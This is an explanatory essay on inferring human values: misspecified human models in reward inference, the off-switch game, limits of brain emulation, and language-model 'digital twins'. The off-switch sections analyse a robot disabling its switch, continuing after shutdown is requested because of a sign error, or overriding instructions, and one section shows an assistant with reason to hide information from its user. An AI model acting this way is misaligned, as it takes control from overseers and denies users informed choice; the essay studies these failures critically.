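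Small errors in the observed behaviour can also be serious. If β is 1, Marta takes porridge 50.5 per cent of the time when she prefers it to toast by 0.02, and 49.5 per cent of the time when she prefers toast by the same amount. An assistant that misjudges the frequency by one percentage point can therefore get her preference backwards. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of failure can happen in every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, including noisy rationality, even if the machine rules out very small reward functions.

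These are worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if nobody is likely to have either of them. The reversal in the breakfast example also counts as complete on this scale, although Marta would lose only 0.02 by getting the wrong breakfast. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting which reward functions the machine considers might avoid some of the failures. It is difficult to do this without excluding the true one.

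### When the error stays bounded

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether better models of people lead to better estimates of what they want. Their first result is negative. When actions can vary continuously, as when steering a car, they can always construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is very close to what the machine's model predicts but whose reward function is very far from the one the machine infers.

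The construction is artificial. It gives the person a sudden, very narrow spike of extra probability at the exact actions the machine happened to record. The spike can be so narrow that her behaviour as a whole hardly changes. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to behave like this, and they prove a more hopeful result for cases without such spikes:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

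Here θ stands for the numbers that describe the person's reward function. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model predicts her actions, averaged over the states she visits. The constant c measures how sharply action probabilities change with θ. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, or a typical error of about 0.2. Halving that typical error requires reducing D to a quarter.

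The result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause her to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this natural-sounding condition fails.

They also assume that only one value of θ fits the data, which excludes the hidden shaping behind Skalse and Abate's result about discount factors. The two groups also measure error differently. If someone prefers porridge to toast by 0.02 and we infer that they prefer toast by 0.02, the error is tiny if we compare the numbers but a complete reversal if we compare the rankings. The theorems are therefore compatible, and the practical question is which assumptions are closer to the truth.

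Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee can be weak. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues prove that D is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest possible reward, γ̃ the assumed discount factor and γ\* the true one. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the limit is about 8.9. This is nearly 900 times the divergence in the example above. The real divergence may be much smaller, but the formula doesn't promise that.

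The experiments were more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth more. She had a 30 per cent chance of moving in the wrong direction. Some versions of her underestimated that chance, and others cared too little about the future. The learning algorithm modelled her as noisily rational and estimated the value of the goal. Its error grew with the size of the bias, but small differences in behaviour never produced large errors in the inferred reward.

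Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The machine had to infer where the pad was. Its errors were large when it assumed near-perfect play, and they shrank steadily as the researchers mixed in more of a model trained on the recordings.

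This is good evidence that improving a model can help, but the machine had only one number to learn. The researchers also improved the model by changing it to match the recorded behaviour more closely. Someone studying Marta's values wouldn't know how to change their model, because one that fits her behaviour better may still be wrong about what she values.

### Learning the biases

*Human irrationality* found that irrational behaviour sometimes makes a person's values easier to infer, provided that the machine models the right kind of irrationality. For instance, if someone looks only one step ahead, her choice shows which action has the larger immediate reward, whereas a careful planner's choice also depends on later rewards.

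A person's bias misleads a machine that lacks a correct model of it. The study used randomly generated decision problems and a simulated car to compare machines that had this model with machines that always assumed noisy rationality. Having the wrong model did far more damage than changing from one bias to another.

Suppose Marta notices only what is within four steps. A treat worth 1 is two steps away in one direction, and a treat worth 10 is eight steps away in the other. She takes the small one. A machine that models her as a good planner with γ = 0.9 calculates that the small treat is worth 0.81 at the start and the large one 10 × 0.9⁸, or about 4.3. To explain her choice, it has to infer that the distant treat is worth no more than about 1.9.

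A false idea of her options can mislead the assistant just as much. If the oats have run out and the assistant doesn't know, it will conclude that she chose toast over porridge every time she eats toast. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan which found that such errors can be catastrophic.

Machines might instead learn a person's biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using demonstrations from many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem helps explain the difficulty.

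A more limited approach by Reddy and colleagues has worked better. They assumed that people act sensibly on a mistaken idea of how the world works, such as how a vehicle responds to its controls. Learning the mistaken idea made the inferred reward more accurate. But this approach assumes that the errors come from false beliefs, so it would not help with a smoker who knows how harmful cigarettes are.

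### Expecting a teacher who isn't teaching

A machine can also be wrong about whether the person is trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge an objection from earlier research that a robot treating actions as deliberate signals may be more sensitive to this mistake than one taking them literally. Their building task offers a way to work out the risk.

In that task a side block suits either shape, while a top block suits only the tall one. Suppose people want the low shape 20 per cent of the time, and the robot knows this. With the same scoring as before and no careless mistakes, the average scores are:

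| | Person builds as if alone | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects no teaching | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot expects teaching | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The loss comes from people who want the tall shape but aren't trying to teach the robot. Half of them start at the side, and a robot that expects teaching wrongly infers that they want the low shape. Expecting teaching therefore helps only if more than half of people teach. If only 1 per cent of people wanted the low shape, about 98 per cent would have to teach.

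Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. Anyone who learns how it reacts can get either shape, which isn't possible with the literal robot. This argument is strong when the same person uses the robot every day, but weaker when strangers use it, because they may get the wrong shape before they learn how to ask for the right one.

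### The off-switch game

A machine's mistakes about a person's values are less dangerous if the person can stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell ask when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to either let it act or switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that the same game describes any situation where a machine can leave a decision to a person.

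Suppose the robot is considering an action worth +10 to Marta with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If Marta knows which case it is and never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting for her decision is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot's uncertainty about the action's value gives it a reason to keep its off switch working.

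Now suppose Marta makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 when e is below 0.4. In general, if the robot assigns probability p to the action being good, and p is at least one half, it should wait when e is less than 1 − p, that is, when Marta is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

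If the robot is 95 per cent confident that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it will now wait only if Marta errs less than 5 per cent of the time. That would be sensible if its confidence were justified. But suppose the 95 per cent comes from a bad model, the true probability is still 60 per cent, and Marta errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot acts because it values acting at 9 and waiting at 8.5, when acting is actually worth 2 and waiting 5.

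The robot's reason to wait also depends on whether it can get the same information elsewhere. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates a condition from the original analysis, that a robot with another source might prefer to disable its switch, learn the answer and then decide. If it could learn the answer with certainty and without losing anything by doing so, this would be worth 6 in the example above, more than it would get by waiting for anyone who ever makes a mistake.

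*The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and others showing that when people are imperfect, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows every instruction. In the example, if Marta erred 45 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth 1.5 and acting would be worth 2. However, a robot that had mistaken her doughnut habit for a considered preference could use the same argument to ignore her when she asked it to stop buying doughnuts.

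### When the reason to defer disappears

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that a false model can remove the robot's reason to defer. He uses requirements proposed by Soares and colleagues, including that a robot should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, should not prevent anyone from pressing it, and should build other machines only if they obey shutdown commands too. Carey shows that an assistance-game robot can violate these requirements if its reward function contains a sign error.

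Suppose Marta presses the button to stop the robot because its action is worth −10 to her. The robot correctly infers her goal from this, but because a programmer entered a sign wrongly, it calculates the action's value under that goal as +10. It therefore treats her pressing the button as a reason to continue.

Testing might well catch such an obvious error, but Carey notes that many other kinds of misspecification could cause similar problems. Testing could miss the error in the doughnut example, because the robot predicts her behaviour well even though it ranks the two lunches in the wrong order.

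Carey also considers telling the robot to defer whenever it is indifferent between its options. He objects that, in his setting, a robot that can shut itself down would then defer all the time, which would defeat the purpose of letting it act independently.

Another possible reply is to have the robot consider a broader range of models. Suppose it is 95 per cent confident under its main model, but gives a 30 per cent chance that the model is wrong, in which case the action is as likely to be bad as good. Its overall confidence is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815, so it will wait for anyone who errs less than 18.5 per cent of the time, including Marta if she errs 10 per cent of the time. But the robot can't get the 30 per cent figure from her behaviour if the false model fits that behaviour as well as the true one. Considering more models also wouldn't fix a sign error that affected all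 of them.

The robot could also check whether its model fits the person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention that if someone did something very unlikely under every goal, such as placing a block far from the structure, a robot would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. This check would catch some large errors, but it would miss the mistake about Marta's toast unless someone rearranged the kitchen, because the false model otherwise predicts her breakfasts perfectly.

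A third approach is to make deference independent of the robot's estimate of what Marta wants. Soares and colleagues showed how to alter a robot's goals so that it is indifferent to being switched off. *The Veto Variable* treats human override as a penalty that doesn't depend on the robot's goal. For example, the robot might lose 5 points for acting without permission. At 95 per cent confidence, acting would then be worth 4 to the robot, and it would wait for anyone who erred less than 55 per cent of the time. This protects Marta when the robot's confidence is misplaced, but it can leave her worse off when the confidence is justified. If she errs 30 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 6.5 to her, compared with 9 if the robot had acted.

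### When the person and the machine see different things

In the standard assistance game, both players see the whole state of the world. In practice, an assistant may see things that Marta can't, and some of her apparent mistakes may come from missing information.

This usually gives the assistant a reason to inform her. In the earlier example, the action is good with probability 0.6. If Marta misjudges it 30 per cent of the time because she can't see inside the oven, waiting for her is worth 6 − 3 = 3. If a photograph would reduce her errors to 2 per cent, waiting would be worth 5.8, so an assistant that shares her reward should show her the photograph.

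But an assistant that believes Marta is noisily rational may sometimes have a reason to keep her uninformed. Suppose porridge is better than toast by 9 units when the milk is fresh and by 1 unit when it is old. Both cases are equally likely, and only the assistant can see the date on the carton. If it tells Marta the date and β is 1, she almost always takes porridge when the milk is fresh, but only 73 per cent of the time when it is old, and her average gain over eating toast every day is about 4.87. If the assistant hides the date, she acts on the average difference of 5 and takes porridge more than 99 per cent of the time, which raises her average gain to about 4.97.

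If Marta never made mistakes, she would choose porridge every morning whether or not she knew the date, so the assistant would gain nothing by hiding it. The assistant has a reason to hide it only because it believes she might choose badly if she knew.

That belief may be wrong. Suppose she makes no mistakes and prefers toast by 1 unit when the milk is old. If she saw the date, she would choose porridge when the milk was fresh and toast when it was old, for an average gain of 4.5. Without the date, she would eat porridge every day and gain an average of only 4. The assistant would also lose evidence that could have corrected its belief, since she could never turn down porridge because of the milk.

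## How faithful a brain emulation can be, and how faithful it must be

The case for asking an emulation of Marta depends on how faithful the emulation is to her. Its builders would have to work from measurements that leave out much of what happens in a brain, and by late 2025 nobody had reproduced the full behaviour of even a worm.

### From a brain to a running model

Current methods start with a dead brain. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome. Modellers then assign the dynamics, the rules and numbers that determine how each neuron and synapse responds to its inputs. Finally, they run the model, ideally with a simulated body and surroundings, and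 compare it with the original.

Because scanning destroys the brain, nobody could show Marta her emulation's answers and ask whether she agreed with them. Researchers would have to question her while she was alive and keep some of her answers out of the model to test it on later. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a similar test for animals, in which researchers train an animal before scanning it and then check whether the emulation still responds as trained.

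Their roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which a model might work:

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in general terms, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each cell |
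| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity |
| 8 and 9 | How proteins combine, and where they sit in the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

Most experts in an informal poll at a 2007 workshop thought human emulation would need a model somewhere between levels 4 and 6. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. These were educated guesses, and researchers still disagree. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, says there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means.

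All of these guesses assume *scale separation*, meaning that small-scale events affect the larger scale only in ways that a simpler description can capture. An engineer can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits, without modelling the currents in its wires. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains allow a similar short cut at some level. If instead the exact movements of molecules regularly change what a person decides, emulation may be impossible in practice. Experimenters have influenced decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so small causes can have large effects, but brains also work reliably despite a lot of noise.

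### Worms, flies and mice

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Almost forty years later, Zanichelli and colleagues cited models that reproduced a few of its behaviours. One of the most advanced, BAAIWorm (2024), represents 136 of the neurons at roughly level 5, with 14 types of ion channel, and controls a simulated body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm crawls in a realistic zigzag and can follow a chemical trail.

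BAAIWorm's designers tuned its synapses until pairs of neurons became active together about as often as they do in real worms. The correlations in the tuned model typically differed from the real ones by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1 (a mean squared error of 0.076). This is a fair match, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the designers tuned the model to produce it.

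Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms rather than modelling the biology. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to around two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if accuracy kept improving with more data at the same rate.

Worms also differ from each other more than biologists once assumed. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. It's unclear how much this affects their behaviour, but it suggests that a map of a typical human brain may not be enough to emulate a particular person.

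Models of the fruit fly have done better. In 2024 researchers published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Checking the automatic tracing took 33 person-years. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report with Zanichelli, and his colleagues used the map to build a level 4 model of more than 127,000 neurons. They took the relative strength of each connection from the map and used predicted neurotransmitters to decide whether it excited or inhibited the next cell. They had to fit only one number, the overall strength of a synapse.

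Shiu's team then activated the model's neurons for taste and for sensing antenna movement, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model got 91 per cent of 164 predictions right. This is good evidence that we can learn a lot about what a circuit does from its wiring alone. But the predictions were about feeding and grooming, which biologists already understood fairly well, and the researchers had set the model's one free parameter using the feeding circuit. The model also leaves out direct electrical connections between cells and most of the slower effects of brain chemicals. Its neurons stay silent until stimulated, so it lacks the constant activity of a living brain.

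Videos of simulated flies can make brain emulation look more advanced than it is. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a virtual fly with 67 body segments that walks, flies and makes sharp turns much as real flies do. An artificial neural network, trained partly by imitating real flies, controls the body, so its realistic movement tells us little about whether anyone can emulate a fly's brain. A 2024 version of another virtual fly, NeuroMechFly, did use a model based on real neural wiring, but only to process visual input while the virtual fly followed another fly.

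Researchers are still mapping only small pieces of mammalian brains. The largest detailed map of mouse brain, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from neurons. The consortium had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse while it was alive, so the data are unusually valuable for studying how structure relates to activity.

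A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging one would cost $200–300 million and checking the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. Newer software makes far fewer tracing errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues think checking could soon cost about as much as imaging. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years for a complete map of the mouse brain.

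The human brain is roughly 3,000 times larger than a mouse's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as likely a few decades away. Some people expect it much sooner. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a meeting where Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and thought a scan could cost less than $100 million. That is half the lowest Wellcome estimate for imaging a mouse brain. If cost rose in proportion to volume, imaging would have to become about 6,000 times cheaper to meet McIntyre's figure.

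### Many models that fit the same data

Even a perfect map would not show us how the cells behave. Suppose one of Marta's neurons multiplies its input by the strength of a synapse and by its own excitability. With a strength of 2 and an excitability of 3, its output is six times its input. A strength of 3 and an excitability of 2 would give the same output, so we can't tell the two apart from recordings of input and output. Marta's porridge choices raised a similar problem, because they revealed only the product of β and the strength of her preference.

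The difference matters when something changes one number but not the other. If a stress hormone raises each neuron's excitability by 1, the first neuron multiplies its input by 8 and the second by 9. An emulation with the wrong pair of numbers could match Marta on every calm day but differ from her in a crisis.

Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder found the same kind of ambiguity in a realistic circuit. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), they simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a rhythm-producing circuit in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Very different combinations of cell properties and synaptic strengths produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. Zanichelli and colleagues raise the same problem with the Blue Brain Project's model of 4.2 million neurons in a rat's cortex. The model's activity resembled that of real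 brains in several experiments, but its designers had inferred most connections from how close the cells were to each other, and a different arrangement might have produced similar activity.

A connectome removes some of the ambiguity. If the map showed that Marta's synapse had a strength of 2, a recording of the neuron would then show that its excitability was 3. Without the recording, the excitability could be anything. In *Prediction of Neural Activity in Connectome-Constrained Recurrent Networks*, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar used one artificial network as the "brain" and gave a second network the same connections but unknown cell properties. The connections alone often did little to determine the second network's activity. But when the second network was also given recordings from a small subset of the first network's neurons, it could match the first network's activity. These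 networks were far simpler than brains, so it is still unclear how many recordings a real brain would require.

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) dealt with the missing numbers differently, by assuming that the circuit's purpose is to detect motion. They modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, arranged in 721 repeating columns. Cells of the same type shared the same properties, which left far fewer numbers to find. They then adjusted those numbers until the network could detect motion in film clips. The trained network reproduced known features of real fly neurons, including which cells respond to light or dark and which directions of motion certain cells respond to most. This match depended heavily on the model having the right connections, correctly marked as excitatory or inhibitory.

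This is an impressive result for a circuit whose job is well understood. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at the McGovern Institute, thinks the challenge is to do the same for a whole brain, where researchers don't know exactly what most of the circuits do.

The method has another danger if the aim is to learn someone's values. To train a model of the circuits behind Marta's decisions, the modellers would have to specify what those circuits are supposed to achieve. Suppose they assumed that the circuits' purpose was to choose what is best for her in the long run, and adjusted the missing numbers accordingly. The emulation might then buy the salad when Marta would have bought the doughnut. Anyone who later questioned the emulation might mistake its answers for measurements of Marta, even though the modellers had built a normative assumption into it.

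Measuring more of the brain would reduce the need for such assumptions. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the McGovern Institute, argues that the long failure to emulate the worm shows that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. An experiment by Randi and colleagues (2023) supports his argument. They stimulated neurons in worms' heads and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they aren't connected to.

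*Expansion microscopy* could supply some of the chemical data. Researchers make preserved tissue swell until an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses, and attach labels to particular proteins. Activity is harder to measure because the brain must be alive. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1 per cent of the brain, at two images per second, which is too slow to show individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning rules that predict activity from structure in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then applying those rules to larger brains. Nobody knows how well the rules would apply to people. Renaud Jolivet told the Foresight workshop that models also neglect glial cells, which sit among the neurons and may take part in computation.

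In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) argues that most of this detail may be unnecessary. He proposes training a large model to predict brain activity and behaviour together, without representing individual synapses or explaining how they work. Recording from 128 places in the brains of 15 rodents for two years would produce about 100 trillion data points, similar to his estimate of the training data for GPT-4. His main argument is that surgeons can cause emotions, speech and an urge to act by electrically stimulating a patient's brain, so these states don't seem to depend on the particular way the brain usually produces them.

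The proposal is untested. Stimulation shows that an outside cause can put someone into a given state, but a model of Marta also has to predict which state she would reach without it. A fly model by Cowley and colleagues (2024) gives another reason for caution. They trained it on the courtship behaviour of hundreds of flies, with different types of visual neuron silenced in different flies. When they compared the model's internal activity with recordings from five of those types, the correlation was only about 0.35. The model had learned something about the flies' neurons from behaviour, but most of the variation in the neurons' responses remained unexplained.

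### Breakfast, moral questions and years of thought

The fidelity an emulation needs depends on which questions a machine will use it to answer. Everyday choices are the easiest case. Suppose researchers ask Marta 300 questions about food, money and free time before she dies, and don't use her answers to build the emulation. If the emulation matches all 300 answers, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would disagree with her on no more than about 1 per cent of similar questions. They shouldn't expect a perfect score, though, because a faithful emulation should match her answers only about as often as she would if asked again.

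The result would be much weaker evidence about unfamiliar moral questions, such as whether Marta would want doctors to keep her father alive on a ventilator, because the calculation assumes that future questions resemble the ones in the test. Two emulations could give the same answer to every question about breakfast and still disagree about the ventilator, because grief changes the brain in ways that choosing breakfast doesn't.

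Researchers could partly check for this by holding back a whole category of answers. They might adjust the emulation using Marta's answers about food and money, then test it on her answers about friendship and death. Zebrafish researchers have tried a simple version. They recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval fish for two hours and trained a model on eight kinds of situation. When they tested it on a ninth, it predicted the next moment better than events further ahead.

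No test can cover questions Marta never had a chance to answer. The case for trusting the emulation on those questions is that its answers come from the same internal processes as hers did. So how faithfully it reproduces those processes can matter even when two models predict her known choices equally well.

Long reflection also requires the emulation to learn, and learning changes synapses. A model with fixed synapses might answer a question correctly but have no lasting memory of having considered it. Small errors can also build up. Randal Koene, who works on emulation at the Carboncopies Foundation, told the Foresight workshop that limiting this buildup should be a priority.

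Suppose that on each subjective day, meaning a day as the emulation experiences it, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that its values depart from anything Marta's might have become, and that nobody corrects the error. If the risk is the same every day and the days are independent, the chance of no such departure in ten years is

0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6 per cent. Lower daily risks give much better results, though centuries of thought remain difficult:

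| Daily chance of an uncorrected departure | Chance of none in 1 year | In 10 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 69% | 2.6% | Almost zero |
| 0.01% | 96% | 69% | Almost zero |
| 0.001% | 99.6% | 96% | 16% |
| 0.0001% | 99.96% | 99.6% | 83% |

The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of emulations never depart, while the other 10 per cent have a fault that gives them a 1 per cent chance of departing each day. The average risk on the first day is again 0.1 per cent, but the chance that a randomly chosen emulation lasts ten years is now about 90 per cent. Early testing would also be more useful, because most of the faulty emulations would depart within a few months.

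Correction can help just as much. If a regular check caught and reversed 99 of every 100 departures that would otherwise persist, the daily risk would fall from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent, and the ten-year figure would rise from 2.6 to 96 per cent. One such check could run three copies of Marta's emulation and, each night, replace any copy that disagreed with the other two. If each copy had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of departing that day, two or more would do so on only about three days in a million. But all three copies would come from the same scan, so an error in the scan could cause all three to depart in the same way.

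It is also hard to say what the check should look for, since the reason to have an emulation reflect for ten years is that it might change its mind. A check that reversed every large change would prevent this. A check that reversed only some changes would need a standard for telling growth from malfunction, and comparing the emulation with Marta as she was on the day she died wouldn't provide one. Restarting the emulation every morning would stop errors from accumulating, but it would also erase what it had worked out the day before.

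Demonstrating such a low risk may be as hard as achieving it. The daily risk has to be below about 0.003 per cent for a 90 per cent chance of no departure in ten years. To establish this with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would have to observe about 104,000 days (285 years) without a departure. They could spread the testing over many emulations, but the result would then describe the average emulation, and Marta's might be worse. These figures concern only departures in her values, so an emulation that forgot a telephone number could still be good enough for this purpose.

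### Whether the research would make AI safer

Some people want to speed up this work because of the risks from AI. The Foresight Institute describes emulation as a possible way to create software minds that share human values because they are based directly on human brains. If such minds existed in time, they might reduce the danger from AI systems that don't share those values. The institute says this plan requires that highly capable AI not arrive too soon, that a concerted effort be able to speed up emulation significantly, and that the effort not create other serious risks.

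The evidence from animals makes the first two conditions look demanding. If a map of the mouse brain takes another 10 to 15 years, a human emulation would have to follow very quickly to arrive within 20 years, and mapping is only one step. AI already helps to trace neurons and fit models, and it could speed up the work further, but progress in AI would also leave less time to finish it.

The main objection concerns the third condition. Researchers are unlikely to produce a complete human emulation in one step. They would first learn to copy parts of the brain, such as those that learn from a few examples or make plans. AI developers could use these copies immediately, without the parts that make a person care about other people. On this view, the research is harmful at every stage except the last, which most projects would never reach.

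Filling gaps with machine learning could make this worse, because it's much easier to train an artificial part to work well than to work the way Marta's brain does. The result might behave like her for half a minute and then gradually diverge, while being more capable than either a bare connectome or an incomplete emulation with its gaps left unfilled. A single secret project might avoid spreading its discoveries, but it would have to keep them secret for many years while recruiting experts from many fields.

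The strength of the objection depends on whether partial emulations would teach AI developers anything they couldn't discover more easily by other means. The Foresight Institute reports no consensus on this. In the fly and mouse work, much of the help has gone the other way, with AI methods speeding up neuroscience. Mapping the wiring of dead tissue also seems less dangerous than discovering how the brain learns. But an emulation needs the brain's learning rules to reflect for years, so the research most needed for long deliberation may also be the most useful to developers of unsafe AI.

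People who want emulations only as evidence about human values may be able to wait. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* distinguishes the hope that emulations could reduce risk during the development of advanced AI from longer-term uses, such as providing a "ground truth" for human values. For the longer-term uses, researchers could postpone the riskiest work until they had better control of AI. Any machines built in the meantime would have to learn values from another source.

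## Whether a model trained on a person's words and choices can replace a scan

Nobody can scan Marta's brain well enough to emulate it, but developers can already build a model that predicts some of what she would say. They would collect interviews, questionnaire answers, records of her choices, and perhaps recordings of her brain activity. They could train a model on this material or have a general language model read it before each question. A machine could then consult this imitation model instead of an emulation.

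A model trained on Marta's words and choices could be used in the method from *Implementing our considered judgment*, where a program predicts her answers and asks her only occasionally, at random. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post by Christiano, applies this method to machines that make too many decisions for anyone to check. Since Marta rarely has to answer, she can spend hours on a question that the machine had to settle in a second. A machine that predicted her well could therefore follow her considered judgement even in an emergency. Christiano suggests testing this in simple cases by letting people deliberate at length about a past decision and seeing whether a machine or a person better predicts their conclusion.

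### Predicting survey answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test on real people. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants then played economic games for real money and took several surveys, including the General Social Survey, which covers politics, religion, family and work. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. The researchers gave a language model each participant's interview transcript and asked it to answer as that person would.

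The 2024 version reported an accuracy of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is relative to how consistently participants repeated their own answers. If a participant repeats 80 of 100 answers two weeks later and the model predicts 68 of the 100 correctly, the model scores 68/80, or 85 per cent.

A 2026 revision used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and also tried giving it each person's answers to other survey questions. It reports the raw rates of agreement:

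| Source of the prediction | Answers that match the participant's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other people's answers to the target questions | 75.2% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

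These are among the strongest results for predicting individuals. Given the interview and survey answers, Opus 5.5 closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. The 85 per cent figure needs a baseline because, by the same calculation from the raw rates, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 per cent.

The predictions did less well in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predictions from demographic details missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. A machine acting for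 Marta would need information about both her stated values and how she acts in those situations.

### New kinds of question

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins" of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. The twins were language models that read most of a person's answers and predicted the rest, which came from a pricing study and well-known experiments on biases. Predictions on numerical scales lost marks in proportion to their distance from the real answer, so predicting 6 when someone answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 83 per cent. The twins averaged 71.7 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for people answering the same questions again and 59.2 per cent for random guesses. The twins were therefore 88 per cent as accurate as people's own repeat answers, but random guesses were already 72 per cent as accurate.

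In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), many of the same researchers gave the twins a harder test, inviting the participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation. The twins, which were given hundreds of each person's answers, scored 74.8 per cent. That was 1.4 points higher than a model given no information about the person, which scored 73.4 per cent. A model given only the person's demographic details scored 74.6 per cent.

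The personal answers helped more with telling people apart. Across participants, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 using demographic details alone. Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time, and so is a model that predicts 3 and 5, but the second model's predictions correctly show which person feels less in control.

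The twins also did better at reproducing famous results than new ones. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to accept whichever option is already selected, in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the language model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. If so, a high score on familiar questions may partly reflect the model's training on published psychology.

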